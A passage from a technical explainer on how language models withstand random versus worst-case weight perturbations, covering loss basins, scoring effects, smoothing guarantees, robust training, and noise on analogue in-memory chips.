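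Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any flat region, while the basin of the 32-billion-weight version was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider basin in LLaMA2 with 13 billion weights than with 7 billion. But a wider basin for random changes does not mean that a model is safer against the worst-case change. By the 1/√k rule, a random change to 7 billion weights has only about a hundred-thousandth of the worst-case first-order effect, so random tests become less informative about deliberate changes as models grow.

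### The score decides whether there is a basin

The two groups disagree about capabilities other than safety. Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA2's scores on three school and university subjects changed gradually, with no basin. In two of the subjects, the score peaked slightly away from the original weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how answers are scored. They mark the written answer as right or wrong, while they say the earlier tests used the probability the model gave to each answer.

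Suppose weight noise lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer from 90% to 60%. A score based on probability falls immediately, but the model still writes the same answer. Similarly, noise can shrink a classifier's margin without changing the label it predicts. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, its basin also became a smooth slope.

They argue that a basin is more than this threshold effect, because noise often changes the wording of a response while the final answer stays correct. This suggests that the meaning is somewhat stable, but the threshold could still be the main reason for the flat bottom.

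Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, moves the weights in directions that are neither random nor worst-case. Chen and colleagues found that the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version resembled a random one, while the basin was narrower and sharper along the direction produced by training on a general instruction dataset. *AsFT* (2025) similarly reports that the safe range is much wider along the direction in which safety training moved the weights than along a harmful one. Any measurement of a basin's width therefore needs to be reported with its direction.

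### From tolerance to noise to a guarantee

Tolerance to random noise does give some protection against the worst case, through the same randomised smoothing that produces certified radii for inputs. Here the noise goes into the weights. If noise of standard deviation σ leaves an average score of p, then after any shift of the weights by an L2 distance s, the average score under the same noise is at least

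Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.61 at a distance of 0.003 and drops to 0.5 at 0.0038. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise with this σ moves each weight by about 0.003, so its typical length is about 251. The guarantee therefore covers a distance about 65,000 times shorter than the random changes the model tolerates. Most of this gap again comes from the factor of √k, which depends only on the number of weights.

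Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed distance of about 0.01, but the guaranteed score at that distance is only 0.02 when p = 0.9. The long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B is at a distance of 152 from the original, which is within the radius of the random basin but far beyond any guaranteed distance. The guarantee also applies to the average score of models with noisy weights, not to the score of one model with fixed weights.

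### Training against each kind of change

Sun and colleagues train against worst-case changes by penalizing the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-34's accuracy under a gradient-guided weight change with an L2 length of 0.2 from 71.4% to 87.9%. Accuracy with no weight change also rose, from 94.3% to 96.1%. But at a length of 0.5, accuracy was only 21.4% with the penalty and 13.8% without it.

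Chen and colleagues instead train against random changes, by computing each gradient at weights with fresh Gaussian noise added. They tried this on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.035 raised the loss of an ordinarily trained model from 3.05 to 7.41, but raised the noise-trained model's loss only from 3.11 to 3.52. A standard method that targets the worst nearby weights also helped, though less, with losses under noise of 5.01 and 6.62 at its two settings. These results don't show whether the noise-trained model would also withstand a gradient-guided change.

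### Noise in analogue hardware

Random changes are the right test for analogue in-memory chips. These chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply inputs by weights inside the memory, but the stored value is never exactly the intended one. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models this error as zero-mean Gaussian noise whose size depends on the weight and on a maximum weight. The noise's first-order effect on the loss therefore averages to zero, as in Theorem 1, and the average damage comes from curvature.

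A language model's tolerance to noise on such chips also depends on how it generates text. Most models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of one) at a time and cannot revise it. Diffusion language models start from rough or masked text and fill it in over several rounds, so they finalize each token later. In measurements on a cluster of 16 chips, *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that diffusion models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as autoregressive ones, and attributed the difference to this delay. The delay gives the model more context before an error becomes final, but an attacker who chooses the weight changes could target the final rounds.
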